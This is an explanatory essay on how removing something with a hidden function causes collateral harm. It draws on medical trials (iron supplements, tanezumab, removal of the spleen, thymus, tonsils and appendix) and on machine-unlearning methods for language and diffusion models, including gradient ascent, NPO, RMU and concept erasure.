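The largest test took place on Pemba, an island off Tanzania where malaria was then intense. Sazawal and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned about 24,000 children under three to daily iron and folic acid, the same supplements with zinc, or a placebo. The trial's safety board stopped the iron groups early. Children who received iron were 12% more likely to die or be admitted to hospital (confidence interval 2% to 23%). Deaths alone were 15% higher, but the interval ran from 7% lower to 41% higher, so the evidence for extra deaths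 is much weaker than for extra illness. Folic acid may have contributed, because it can interfere with some malaria drugs.

A companion trial gave the same supplements to young children in southern Nepal, where there was little malaria. Their death rate was 1.03 times that of the placebo group, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.37. On Pemba, the researchers also tested the blood of a smaller group of children and treated their malaria promptly. The harm did not appear in that group, and children who had been short of iron at the start did better with supplements.

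A 2016 Cochrane review by Neuberger and colleagues found that children on iron had 9% fewer episodes of malaria than children on placebo where health services prevented and treated the disease, but 16% more where such services were lacking. The reviewers rated the evidence for both figures as low quality, and places with good malaria services differ from places without them in many other ways. Still, the direction matches the results from Pemba and Nepal, and there is a reasonable mechanism for it. The World Health Organization now recommends iron for children in malarial areas only together with measures to prevent, diagnose and treat malaria.

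This is the clearest medical example of harm that depends on the environment. The supplement was the same, and it disturbed the same biology. A researcher who had run only the Nepalese trial would have seen no sign of danger in thousands of children.

### Pain

Osteoarthritis, the wearing down of joints, is a common cause of chronic pain, and the usual drugs for it can damage the stomach, kidneys and heart. Tanezumab, an antibody, works differently by binding nerve growth factor, a protein that makes pain nerves more sensitive. It relieved pain well in early trials, but then some patients' joints deteriorated unusually fast, and a few needed replacement. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration halted most of the research. Trials later resumed with lower doses and stricter rules about who could take part.

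In the largest of these, Hochberg and colleagues (2021) gave about 3,000 people with hip or knee arthritis one of two doses of tanezumab or a conventional anti-inflammatory painkiller. They counted cases of rapid joint destruction and related bone damage.

| Treatment | Joint events per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| Conventional painkiller | 14.8 |
| Tanezumab, 2.5 mg | 38.3 |
| Tanezumab, 5 mg | 71.5 |

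Most patients on either dose had no such event, so a doctor treating a few dozen people might have seen nothing wrong. The higher dose relieved pain somewhat better than the conventional drug, but the lower dose did not reliably do so. In March 2021 the agency's advisers voted 19 to 1 that the proposed safety measures would not ensure that the benefits outweighed the risks. Pfizer and Eli Lilly ended the program that October.

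Reduced pain may explain some of the joint damage in the tanezumab trial, but probably not all of it. Someone whose knee has stopped hurting may walk on it when they would otherwise have rested it, and people born unable to feel pain often ruin their joints. But if reduced pain were the only cause, treatments that gave similar relief should have led to similar damage. The lower dose of tanezumab led to more than twice as many joint events as the conventional painkiller, even though the two gave similar relief on average.

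Nerve growth factor may help maintain bone or cartilage directly. If so, the patients lost a function of the protein that had little to do with pain. Or the two kinds of relief may differ in a way that averages don't show, since an injection lasts for weeks while a pill wears off and the joint aches again. Earlier trials found that taking tanezumab together with anti-inflammatory drugs raised the risk further, which is consistent with either explanation. As with the sickle cell gene, the treatment acted on an earlier cause of the problem and also disrupted whatever else depended on that cause.

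### When a hidden function matters

The smoke detector principle compares *c*, the harm done by a response, with *p* × *h*, the average harm of not responding. The trials suggest adding *b*, the share of that second harm which something else, such as an antibiotic, would prevent anyway. Suppressing the response then avoids *c* but causes, on average, a harm of *p* × *h* × (1 − *b*).

With the earlier figures and a 5% risk, suppression saves 200 and loses an average of 1,000. If an antibiotic would prevent 90% of the harm, the average loss drops to 100 and suppression becomes worthwhile, even though the defense itself hasn't changed. For iron, bed nets lower *p* and prompt malaria treatment raises *b*, as ciprofloxacin does for *Shigella*. Antibiotics and intensive care may also have made *b* high for most patients in the fever trials, which would explain the results, but no trial has tested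 this, or could test it, by withholding the antibiotics.

This makes it hard to generalize a finding of no harm from one setting to another. Even where the danger is present and nothing else compensates for the loss, a treatment may show no harm because it removed too little of the trait, as may have happened with the fever drugs. Tanezumab shows why it is useful to test several doses. The joint damage roughly doubled when the dose doubled, and a single trial at a very low dose might have missed it.

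The cases also differ in how much a correct theory would have helped. Someone who knew that the body hides iron from pathogens could have predicted harm from iron supplements on Pemba, and some researchers did warn of it. Someone who believed that pain protects joints would have been right to worry about tanezumab, though quite possibly for the wrong reason. Someone who believed that fever helps fight infection would have predicted more deaths among treated patients in the HEAT trial than occurred.

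## What happened when organs thought useless were removed

A drug usually suppresses a useful fever for only a few hours, but removing an organ is permanent, and the patient may not face the danger it protected against until decades later. Surgeons have removed huge numbers of spleens, thymuses, tonsils and appendixes, often believing that patients could easily do without them. The evidence that removal caused harm is strong for the spleen, disputed for the thymus and tonsils, and weak for the appendix.

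### The spleen

The spleen filters the blood and clears away old red cells. In some inherited anemias it destroys red cells too quickly, and taking it out is an effective treatment. Surgeons also remove spleens that have burst in accidents. Most people who lost theirs seemed to live normally.

In 1952 King and Shumacker reported five severe infections in infants after surgeons removed their spleens. Experiments on rats had suggested the same risk in 1919, apparently without much effect on practice. Five cases can't establish a rate. Rothberg and Cokallo, in *Influence of Splenectomy on Resistance to Pneumococcal Infection in Rats*, noted that a later report of 19 severe infections included many children with Cooley's anemia, a debilitating disease that might have made them vulnerable anyway. They also cited an analysis of 107 children without spleens, "only" four of whom had a severe infection.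 That is nearly 4%, a high rate for an infection that often kills.

Larger series confirmed the danger. Ein, Shandling and colleagues (1977), in *The morbidity and mortality of splenectomy in childhood*, followed 182 children for 2 to 15 years. Eleven had serious infections and six died. All but one of the infections came within two years of the operation. The risk falls over time but doesn't go away, although many doctors came to believe that it passed after about five years. *Fatal Delayed-Onset Overwhelming Post-splenectomy Infection 26 Years After Splenectomy* describes one late death, and doctors have recorded an infection 42 years after surgery.

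The bacteria responsible, most often the pneumococcus, have a sugar coating that makes it hard for immune cells to capture them. Specialized cells in the spleen produce antibodies that stick to this coating. Without these cells, an infection that begins like flu can kill within two days.

The same case report puts the lifetime risk of such an infection at about 5% and the death rate at 40–70%, so 2–3.5% of people who lose their spleen would die from one. The risk varies widely between groups. *The sword of Damocles for the splenectomised* gives a risk of 8.2% for children with thalassemia (the modern name for Cooley's anemia) and 1.1% for adults whose spleen ruptured in an accident.

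Small studies can easily miss a harm this rare, especially when it may appear years after the operation. Suppose the 5% risk were spread evenly over 50 years, at 0.1% a year. A study that followed 200 patients for five years would find one infection on average, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. The real risk is concentrated in the early years, especially in small children, which is probably why anyone had noticed it by 1952.

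Doctors can replace part of what the spleen did. Vaccines prepare the rest of the immune system for some, but not all, of the bacterial strains a patient might meet. *Streptococcus pneumoniae Infection in Patients with Asplenia* reports that daily antibiotics reduce pneumococcal infections by 50–63% in people with sickle cell disease, which gradually destroys the spleen. There is no good evidence that lifelong antibiotics help adults whose spleens were surgically removed, although several European countries recommend them.

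*OPSI threat in hematological patients* (Serio, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2013) looked back at 162 adults with blood diseases who had received either vaccines or lifelong penicillin. Seven of them (4%) still developed the infection. The study had no untreated group, so it can't show how many cases the precautions prevented. Fragments of a ruptured spleen often regrow elsewhere in the abdomen, but this tissue may not give enough protection. Doctors found such fragments or small accessory spleens in 10 of 39 people who had died of these infections.

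Surgeons now try to save an injured spleen. If they can't stop the bleeding, removing the spleen is clearly right, because a 1.1% risk of a later infection is much smaller than the risk of bleeding to death.

### The thymus

The thymus sits in front of the heart and produces T cells, which recognize some cancers as well as infections. It is most active in early childhood and then slowly turns to fat. Children born without a working thymus have severe immune deficiency, but doctors long assumed adults had all the T cells they needed. Heart surgeons often removed the thymus to get a better view.

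In 2023 Kameron Kooshesh and colleagues tested this assumption in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using records from Massachusetts General Hospital. They compared 1,146 adults whose thymus had been removed with patients of similar age, sex and race who had heart or chest surgery but kept theirs.

| Within five years of surgery | Thymus removed | Thymus kept | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
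|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 8.1% | 2.8% | 2.9 (1.7 to 4.8) |
| Developed cancer | 7.4% | 3.7% | 2.0 (1.3 to 3.2) |

Autoimmune disease was about equally common in the two groups overall. It was more common after thymus removal (12.3% against 7.9%) only when the researchers excluded patients who had an infection, cancer or autoimmune disease before surgery. They also tested the blood of 22 patients without a thymus and 19 with one, on average 14 years after surgery. A marker of newly made T cells was about two-thirds lower in the patients without a thymus. This is fairly direct evidence that the adult thymus still works, though the sample was small.

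Matching on age, sex and race doesn't account for why these patients had the operation. Kaminski (2024), in *Perspective on thymectomy in adults*, points out that 871 of the 1,146 had a cancerous or suspicious mass in the thymus. About 100 others had myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that causes muscle weakness, and the drugs for it can raise the risk of infection and cancer.

People with tumors of the thymus do badly whether or not the thymus is removed. *Cancer risk and cause-specific mortality among people with thymoma* (2026) followed 3,051 Americans with the most common such tumor and found that they died at 2.86 times the rate of the general population, almost the same ratio as in the 2023 study. Some of the excess could be due to surgery, since the figure includes patients who had it. But patients whose whole thymus was removed died at about a third of the rate of those who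 had no operation. Surgeons choose patients fit enough for surgery, so this doesn't prove that removal saved them, but if losing the thymus were the main cause of the deaths, one would expect the opposite.

The original team repeated its analysis with a new control group of patients from the hospital's general medical practice (Kooshesh, Foy and colleagues, 2024, *Cancer Versus Cardiac Mortality Risk with Adult Thymectomy*). Patients without a thymus again had more than twice the controls' risk of death over five years. This addresses the complaint that heart surgery patients are an odd comparison, but the complaint about tumors remains because the new controls had no thymic mass either. Cancer caused 81% of deaths in the patients without a thymus, and their cancers included thymic tumors.

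The timing also fits the theory poorly. If losing the thymus slowly weakened the body's defenses against cancer, the gap between the groups should widen over the years. But in the follow-up analysis, the risk of cancer was 2.4 times as high over the first five years and only 1.3 times as high over several decades. That pattern seems more likely to reflect a difference that existed before the operation.

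Other studies found no harm, though some have the reverse problem. Shelly, Ani and colleagues, in *Long‐Term Cancer and Mortality After Thymectomy*, matched 398 thymectomy patients with people who had coronary bypass or valve surgery. Mortality over ten years was 0.78 times the controls' rate, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.13. But people who need a bypass have serious heart disease, and their deaths could hide considerable harm in the thymectomy group. A Finnish comparison with hernia patients, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Controversies and consensus on immune function and long-term health risks*, is more persuasive. It found a ratio of 0.93, a difference well within chance.

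Most patients with myasthenia gravis have no thymic tumor, so tumors are less likely to confound their cancer rates after the thymus is removed. Vessey and Doll (1972), in *Thymectomy and Cancer*, followed 382 of these patients for up to 25 years after surgery. Five died of cancers outside the thymus, compared with 5.5 expected from national rates. With so few deaths, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.1 times the expected rate, so the study can't quite exclude a doubling.

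One large study that didn't involve surgery supports a role for the adult thymus. Bernatz, Prudente and colleagues (2026), in *Thymic health consequences in adults*, trained a program to score the thymus on chest scans and applied it to 27,612 people. In the larger of their two groups, 13.4% of people with scores in the top quarter died within 12 years, compared with 25.5% in the bottom quarter. Adjusting for age, sex, smoking and existing diseases shrank the reduction in death rate from roughly half to 23%. A healthy thymus may prolong life, but the adjustments can't rule out that poor health wears out the thymus.

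The adult thymus very probably has a function, but nobody has shown that losing it shortens lives. Surgeons can usually decide whether to remove it without settling that question. A tumor has to come out, and a randomized trial showed that removing the thymus makes myasthenia gravis milder. Removing a healthy thymus during heart surgery only makes the operation somewhat more convenient, so even a modest chance of harm is reason enough to leave it. Kaminski, who rejects the broader conclusions of the 2023 study, also opposes removing the organ without need.

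### The tonsils and adenoids

Tonsils and adenoids are patches of immune tissue at the back of the throat and nose that respond to microbes a child inhales or swallows. Surgeons often remove them when swelling blocks breathing during sleep or when infections keep coming back.

In 2018 Sean Byars, Stephen Stearns and Jacobus Boomsma used Danish health registries to study about 1.2 million children born between 1979 and 1999. They compared children who had their tonsils or adenoids removed before age nine with those who didn't, and counted later diagnoses up to age 30 at most. Removing the tonsils was associated with 2.7 times the risk of diseases of the upper respiratory tract (confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8), or about 19 extra cases per 100 children. Removing both tonsils and adenoids was associated with a 17% higher risk of infectious disease, or roughly two extra cases per 100, given that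 about 12% of children without surgery had such a disease.

Relative risks can be misleading here. Adenoid removal was associated with twice the risk of chronic obstructive lung disease, but the disease is so rare before age 30 that this meant very few extra cases.

AJMC's *Adenoid tonsil removal linked to increased risk of respiratory allergic disease later* reports the surgeon Richard Rosenfeld's objection that sicker children are the ones who have surgery. Children with asthma, allergies and frequent infections see more specialists, he noted, and so become candidates for an operation. The registries also lacked data on tobacco smoke at home and on antibiotics. The Danish team had tried to account for earlier illness by excluding children who, before they turned nine, already had a diagnosis from the disease group being studied. EBSCO, a publisher of medical reference works, judged that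 this helped only slightly, because diagnostic codes miss much of what makes a child sickly.

The pattern of results strengthens the objection. By far the largest effect was on upper respiratory disease, which is close to the reason many of these children had surgery. In a much smaller study, reviewed in *The Immunological Consequences of Pediatric Adenotonsillectomy*, doctors examined children directly. The 160 who had had their tonsils removed had no more respiratory infections than the 302 who hadn't. The children without tonsils showed slight immune changes that the researchers thought unimportant.

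Autoimmune disease is less likely to have been a reason for the surgery. Among 179,875 Swedes whose tonsils had been removed, 5,357 developed an autoimmune disease, 1.34 times the expected number, according to *Association between childhood tonsillectomy and increased risk of autoimmune disease*. If the operation caused the whole excess, it caused about eight extra cases per 1,000 people. But something else might make people prone to both inflamed tonsils and autoimmune disease, and a comparison with the general population can't distinguish that from an effect of the operation.

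The Danish researchers accept that severe cases need surgery. They recommend delaying it where possible so that the immune system can develop first, according to the University of Melbourne's *Tonsil and adenoid removal associated with long-term risks*. Surgery brings an immediate benefit to a child who stops breathing at night, and the possible harm is small and uncertain. Waiting seems sensible for a child with a few sore throats a year, particularly as many children outgrow the problem.

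### The appendix

The appendix, a narrow pouch where the small intestine meets the large one, was long the standard example of a useless organ. Bollinger and colleagues proposed in 2007 that it stores useful gut bacteria. The bacteria live there in a biofilm, a sticky layer that protects them. Because the appendix is a dead end, diarrhea doesn't easily flush them out, and they could recolonize the colon afterwards. *Prior Appendicectomy and Gut Microbiota Re-Establishment in Adults after Bowel Preparation* adds that people are rarely born without an appendix and that its bacteria are more varied than the colon's. This argument rests mostly on the organ's form, which Nesse considered weak evidence.

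*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea, typically after antibiotics have killed its competitors. If the theory is right and the appendix restores those competitors, people without an appendix should have more trouble with *C. difficile*.

*Mucosal Immunity and the Gut-Microbiota-Brain-Axis in Neuroimmune Disease* reports that Im and colleagues found in 2011 that patients who still had an appendix were 0.4 times as likely to have a *Clostridium difficile* infection return. The same review mentions studies in which people with an appendix had the infection more often. Franko and colleagues saw no effect on recurrence. *The Impact of Appendectomy in Clostridium difficile Infection*, which looked at 862 hospital patients, 122 of them without an appendix, also found no effect on recurrence.

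That last result doesn't rule out a small benefit from the appendix. If about a fifth of patients relapse, which is typical, a study of 122 patients can measure the rate only to within about seven percentage points either way, so it could easily miss an increase from 20% to 25%. Im's result implies that losing the appendix multiplies the risk by 2.5, and an effect that large would probably have shown up. A large benefit therefore looks unlikely, at least in hospitals with modern treatment. The reserve might matter more where epidemics of diarrhea are common and everyone nearby has lost their gut bacteria too, but hospital records from rich countries can't test that.

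The appendix thus plausibly has a hidden function, but this has not been proven. Appendicitis can kill. Antibiotics alone often cure it, but in a large American trial about three in ten patients given antibiotics had the operation within 90 days. If losing the appendix does make *C. difficile* return, doctors can restore the patient's gut bacteria, as the appendix is thought to do, by putting bacteria from a healthy donor into the colon.

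### Comparing the four organs

| | When harm appeared | Who was harmed | Can anything replace the function? | Is removal still worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen | Mostly within two years, sometimes after decades | Mainly young children and people with blood diseases | Partly, with vaccines and antibiotics | Yes, for uncontrolled bleeding and some blood diseases |
| Thymus | Within five years, if surgery was the cause | Unclear, because most of those studied had a thymic mass | No established replacement | Yes, for tumors and myasthenia gravis, but not for convenience |
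| Tonsils and adenoids | Between childhood and age 30, if surgery was the cause | Possibly children who had surgery early | Probably, by other immune tissue | Yes, in severe cases |
| Appendix | No agreed harm | Possibly people with repeated *C. difficile* | Yes, with donated gut bacteria | Yes, for many cases of appendicitis |

Doctors tended to recognize a harm sooner when it was unusual. Overwhelming infection is so rare in healthy infants that five cases after spleen removal were enough to alert doctors, even without a control group. Cancer and sore throats are common whether or not a surgeon has removed anything, so an increase shows up only in a comparison, which is reliable only if the two groups were alike to begin with. The harm from removing tonsils is therefore less certain than the harm from removing the spleen, even though the evidence on tonsils covers more than a million Danish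 children.

Knowing that an organ has a function also doesn't settle by itself whether to remove it, because the decision depends on the benefit of removal too. Surgeons rightly remove a spleen that won't stop bleeding, even though its function is certain. The function of the adult thymus is much less certain, but removing it during heart surgery has so little benefit that leaving it in place is the better choice.

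## Why removing one thing from a network damages others

A neural network does not store each piece of knowledge in a separate part, so removing one piece can damage others. The amount of damage depends partly on the unlearning method and partly on how the network has stored the knowledge.

### Gradient ascent with a retain term

Gradient ascent is still among the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026). The method lowers *p*, the probability that the model gives to the correct text, for the forget set. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on the retain set, which raises *p* there, so that the program minimizes

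*L* = *λ* × (average of log *p* over the forget set) − (average of log *p* over the retain set).

The number *λ* sets the weight of the first term. The second term maintains the model's performance on the retain set, but nothing protects what is outside both sets.

One problem is that training to lower the logarithm of an answer's probability *p* has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm has no lower limit. Cutting *p* from 0.005 to 0.0005 lowers the logarithm as much as cutting it from 0.5 to 0.05, although at 0.005 the model has already lost the answer for practical purposes. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that in a simple classifier, the gradient from an example stays about the same size after the classifier has forgotten it. The weights therefore keep drifting, in proportion to the number of training steps.

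They also tested the method on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They taught all 200 to the language model Llama-2-7B, then tried to make it behave as if it had never seen some of them. When the target was 1% of the data, gradient ascent came closest to this goal at its sixth step, with or without a retain term, and then rapidly got worse. In a harder task without the retain term, the model eventually wrote gibberish. Developers can stop early, but the right moment varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

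The other problem would remain even if developers stopped at the perfect moment. Let **f** be the gradient of the loss on a forget example, which is a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Let **o** be the same list for some other text. Gradient ascent moves the weights a small distance *η* along **f**, which changes the loss on the other text by approximately

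*η* × (**f** · **o**),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In a network with only two weights, **f** = (2, 1) and **o** = (1, 2) give 4*η*, so the model gets worse at the other text. If **o** is (−1, 2) instead, the change is zero. Both texts still depend on both weights, but a step that harms one leaves the other alone.

A retain example with gradient **r** adds a correction, and the change becomes *η* × (*λ* **f** · **o** − **r** · **o**). The correction helps with the other text only if **r** · **o** is large, meaning that training on the retain set also improves the model on that text. The damage is greatest for text that has much in common with the forget set and little with the retain set. This fits the observation in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) that such methods work best when the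 forget and retain sets produce clearly different gradient directions.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to stop the drift. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones. If *p*₀ is the probability that the original model gave to a forget-set answer, the forget term becomes

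*L* = (2/*β*) × average of log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*).

This can't fall below zero, so the push fades as *p* shrinks. For each example, the gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by

*W* = 2*p*^*β* / (*p*^*β* + *p*₀^*β*).

At the start, *p* equals *p*₀ and *W* is 1. With *β* = 1, *W* drops to 0.18 when the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. With *β* = 0.1, *W* is still 0.77 at a hundredth, and as *β* approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights drift with the logarithm of the number of steps, far more slowly than under gradient ascent.

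On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that could make a model forget 10% of the data convincingly while keeping most of its other abilities. Putting more weight on the retain term made it possible to forget 50% or even 90%, and up to a point it also improved the forgetting itself. The researchers suggest that the retain term preserves the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model behaves like one that was never trained on TOFU's authors.

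NPO does much less to prevent damage through shared weights. *W* scales each example's gradient without changing its direction, and because every *W* starts at 1, the first step is identical to a step of gradient ascent. If **f** · **o** is large, the model starts getting worse on the other text immediately, though NPO then limits how much worse it gets. TOFU is also an easy test of this damage, because the authors it covers are fictional and little else in the model can depend on them. Real subjects such as virology have many more connections to the rest of what the model knows.

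### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. RMU minimizes

*L* = average of ‖**h** − *c***u**‖² over the forget set + *α* × average of ‖**h** − **h**₀‖² over the retain set.

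Here **h** is the list of activations a word produces at one chosen layer, and **h**₀ is the list the original model produced there. The double bars measure the length of the difference. The program picks a random direction **u** once and keeps it, and *c* sets how far to push the activations along it. The first term drives the activations for every word of hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. For Zephyr-7B, an open language model, the researchers applied both terms at layer 7 and changed weights only in layers 5 to 7.

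The later layers receive activations that are much larger than usual and can't process them. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in each word it generates, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

RMU trains toward a fixed target, so it doesn't diverge as gradient ascent does. Its damage comes mainly from what the retain set leaves out. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because training on text close to the hazardous material tended to teach that material back to the model. This left the subjects closest to the hazardous material with the least protection. Zephyr-7B's score on ordinary virology questions fell to about the level of guessing,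 while its overall score on the MMLU exam fell by one point.

Individual words can also disrupt an unlearned model, because the forget term applies to every word in the hazardous text, including harmless ones. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that a single ordinary word from the forget set could make an unlearned model misbehave on an unrelated question. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, except that here the developers plant it by accident. They found the same weakness in methods based on NPO.

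### Measuring entanglement

Each of these methods does more harm when the forget and retain sets share more structure inside the network. Researchers usually measure this entanglement from activations, by checking whether the two sets of examples form separate clusters. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, use the ratio

entanglement = (spread within the forget set + spread within the retain set) / (separation between the two sets).

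Spread is the average squared distance of the examples from their own set's center. Separation is the average squared distance of the two centers from the center of all the data. Suppose each example is a single number, both sets are the same size, and each has a spread of 1. If their centers are at 0 and 10, the overall center is at 5 and the score is 2/25, or 0.08. If their centers are at 0 and 2, the score is 2/1, or 2.

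Zhao and colleagues chose groups of 3,000 training images with low, medium and high entanglement and tried to make image classifiers forget them. Every algorithm did worse when entanglement was high. Methods that teach the model a wrong label for each forgotten image did especially badly, perhaps because the model also applied the wrong label to similar images it was supposed to remember.

This doesn't establish that entanglement was the cause. The researchers kept the model the same and varied which images it had to forget, so the groups of images may have differed in other ways. They chose the images by distance from the center of the data, which could also affect how unusual the images were. The same paper found that unusual images, which a model has to memorize one by one, are harder to unlearn.

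### A test that changes the model instead

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology articles, which made up about 3.7% of the text. The retain set covered subjects such as history, geography and culture. They used a third group of articles, on medicine, chemistry and the environment, only for testing.

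They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, to separate it from the other subjects. Biology articles could change only the weights in the reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, the program switched that part off so that the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. The six models used this method for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their training. Developers can also use it to remove knowledge by deleting the reserved part afterwards, but here the researchers left that part in place. By three measures, biology became more distinct from the other subjects, with the largest change between the 40% and 60% models.

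They then unlearned biology from all six with three methods. The first, weighted gradient ascent, adds a retain term to gradient ascent and pushes harder on words that the model predicts confidently. The second, weight divergence regularization, trains on the retain set while moving the weights as far as possible from their starting values. The third was RMU. They did not test NPO.

The models can be compared fairly only if they have forgotten the same amount, so each was compared at the point where its loss on biology had risen by 0.4. This rise means that the probability the model assigns to the correct next word in a biology article has fallen by about a third.

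| Method | Retained performance lost by the most separated models, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times less |
| RMU | About 4 times less |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times less |

Separation helped most clearly with weighted gradient ascent. The three more separated models did much better than the three less separated ones, and the ordinary model did worst at every level of forgetting. RMU followed the same pattern, except that the 20% model did about as well as the most separated ones. RMU also did very little harm to the retain set in any of the models, so a fourfold reduction in that harm matters less in practice. With weight divergence regularization, the differences were within the margin of error, possibly because that method has no forget set and so doesn't target biology.

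Unlearning damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment more than knowledge of the retained subjects, as expected from the gradient calculation above. Separation again reduced the damage about fourfold under weighted gradient ascent. There was no clear order under RMU.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, since the special training may have altered other properties of the models. The most obvious is where knowledge is stored, because the training was designed to concentrate biology in a few weights. That may make it easier to remove whether or not its activations overlap with anything else. The models are also tiny by current standards, and they learned from an encyclopedia with neatly labeled topics. Still, the experiment rules out the explanation that some forget sets are just harder to unlearn, which earlier work could not do.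 It is good evidence that the way a network stores knowledge is a cause of collateral damage.

### A lower limit on the damage

If entanglement causes the damage, a better algorithm may only be able to reduce it so far. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tried to calculate the limit for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a written prompt. Developers try to erase concepts, such as an artist's style or a type of object, from these models. The erasure can fail because the concept survives or because related concepts are damaged. For example, a model that no longer draws a horse when asked for one may still draw it when asked for a jockey at a racetrack, or it may lose the ability to draw donkeys. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, also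 found a tension between avoiding side effects and resisting prompts designed to bring the concept back.

Wang and colleagues record the activations that each prompt produces at one layer and one step of the drawing process. All the prompts that lead to a picture of a horse mark out a region in the space of possible activations, and other concepts have regions of their own. Their result is

*γ* ≥ *κ*(1 − *ε*)/*L*.

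| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *γ* | The damage, measured as the average distance that erasure moves the activations for prompts about other concepts |
| *κ* | The share of the erased concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts, from 0 to 1 |
| *ε* | The highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the erased concept |
| *L* | The most that the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit |

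One assumption is that the probability of producing a horse changes by at most a finite amount *L* per unit of movement in the activations. Before erasure, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse with probability 1. Afterwards the probability is at most *ε*, a drop of at least 1 − *ε*, so the activations for that prompt must have moved by at least (1 − *ε*)/*L*.

The other assumption is that erasure moves every activation in the horse region by at least this minimum distance, including any from donkey prompts. If a share *κ* of the prompts about other concepts have activations in that region, then prompts about other concepts move by at least *κ* times the minimum on average.

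With hypothetical values of 0.1 for *L* and 0.05 for *ε*, the minimum distance is 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. The researchers estimated *κ* at 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle" in the image model Stable Diffusion.

- Horse: *γ* is at least 0.81 × 9.5, or about 7.7.
- Castle: *γ* is at least 0.27 × 9.5, or about 2.6.

With the same *L* and *ε*, the minimum damage from erasing "horse" is at least three times the minimum for "castle". To lower the minimum for "horse" to 2.6, a developer would have to accept an *ε* of about 0.68, which hardly counts as erasure. These damage figures are distances between activations, and they don't translate directly into a number of spoiled pictures.

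### What the erasers did

The study tested thirteen erasure methods on five concepts. On average, no method both suppressed more than 90% of the pictures of the target and kept more than 80% of the model's ability to draw neighboring concepts. STEREO, the most thorough method when a prompt named the target, kept only 18% of that ability. The table compares STEREO with two other methods.

| Method | Horse erased | Horse's neighbors kept | Castle erased | Castle's neighbors kept |
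|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 100% | 15% | 100% | 32% |
| AdvUnlearn | 97.5% | 71% | 100% | 83% |
| SEOT | 81.5% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Neighbors did worse when the target was "horse" than when it was "castle", as the theory predicts. But STEREO also ruined most pictures of castle's neighbors, which the other two methods avoided. Much of its damage therefore came from the method itself. After STEREO erased "horse", the model kept only 27% of its ability to draw unrelated things such as jellyfish, so the damage spread beyond animals that resemble horses. SEOT did less damage partly because it erased less of the target. When prompts only hinted at a horse, the model still drew one 38.5% of the time after SEOT, compared with 7.5% after STEREO.

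Some of the apparent damage is the intended erasure. The neighbors of "horse" include mares, stallions, foals and ponies, which are horses. All five neighbors of "dog" are dogs, such as labradors and beagles, and a model that has lost the concept of a dog should fail to draw them. After STEREO erased "dog", the model kept under 2% of its ability to draw these neighbors, which suggests that the erasure worked well. Donkeys are a better test of side effects because they aren't horses. They alone overlap with 41% of the horse region, more than all of castle's neighbors together, and pictures of donkeys did get worse after STEREO erased "horse".

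Five more targets gave weaker support. Averaged over four methods, the share of neighbors kept fell from 65% for "snake" (*κ* = 0.37) to 59% for "car" (*κ* = 0.83). The method mattered far more, since STEREO kept at most 27% of neighbors for any of these targets, while another method, ESD, kept at least 74%.

### How far to trust the limit

The proof needs a further assumption, which Wang and colleagues state in an appendix. They assume that the share of prompts about other concepts that fall inside the horse region is at least as large as *κ*, the share of the horse region that other concepts overlap. That can't be right for a broad range of concepts. The experiments used a list of 65 concepts, including seven neighbors of "horse". Even if every prompt about those seven fell inside the horse region, they would make up only 11% of the prompts about the other 64 concepts, well short of 81%.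 The limit makes more sense as a claim about near neighbors only.

The minimum movement is also open to question, because it assumes much of what the theorem is supposed to show. Erasing "horse" has to change what happens to horse prompts, but it may not have to disturb a donkey prompt with similar activations, since a sufficiently precise method might treat the two differently. In the paper's tests, all six methods moved the activations of related animals more than those of castles and cars, but a future method might do better.

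The measurements of *κ* are also somewhat fragile. Castle's value is 0.27 halfway through the drawing process but 0.77 at an earlier step, where it is almost the same as horse's. The researchers rely on the order of the concepts, which changes less than the values do.

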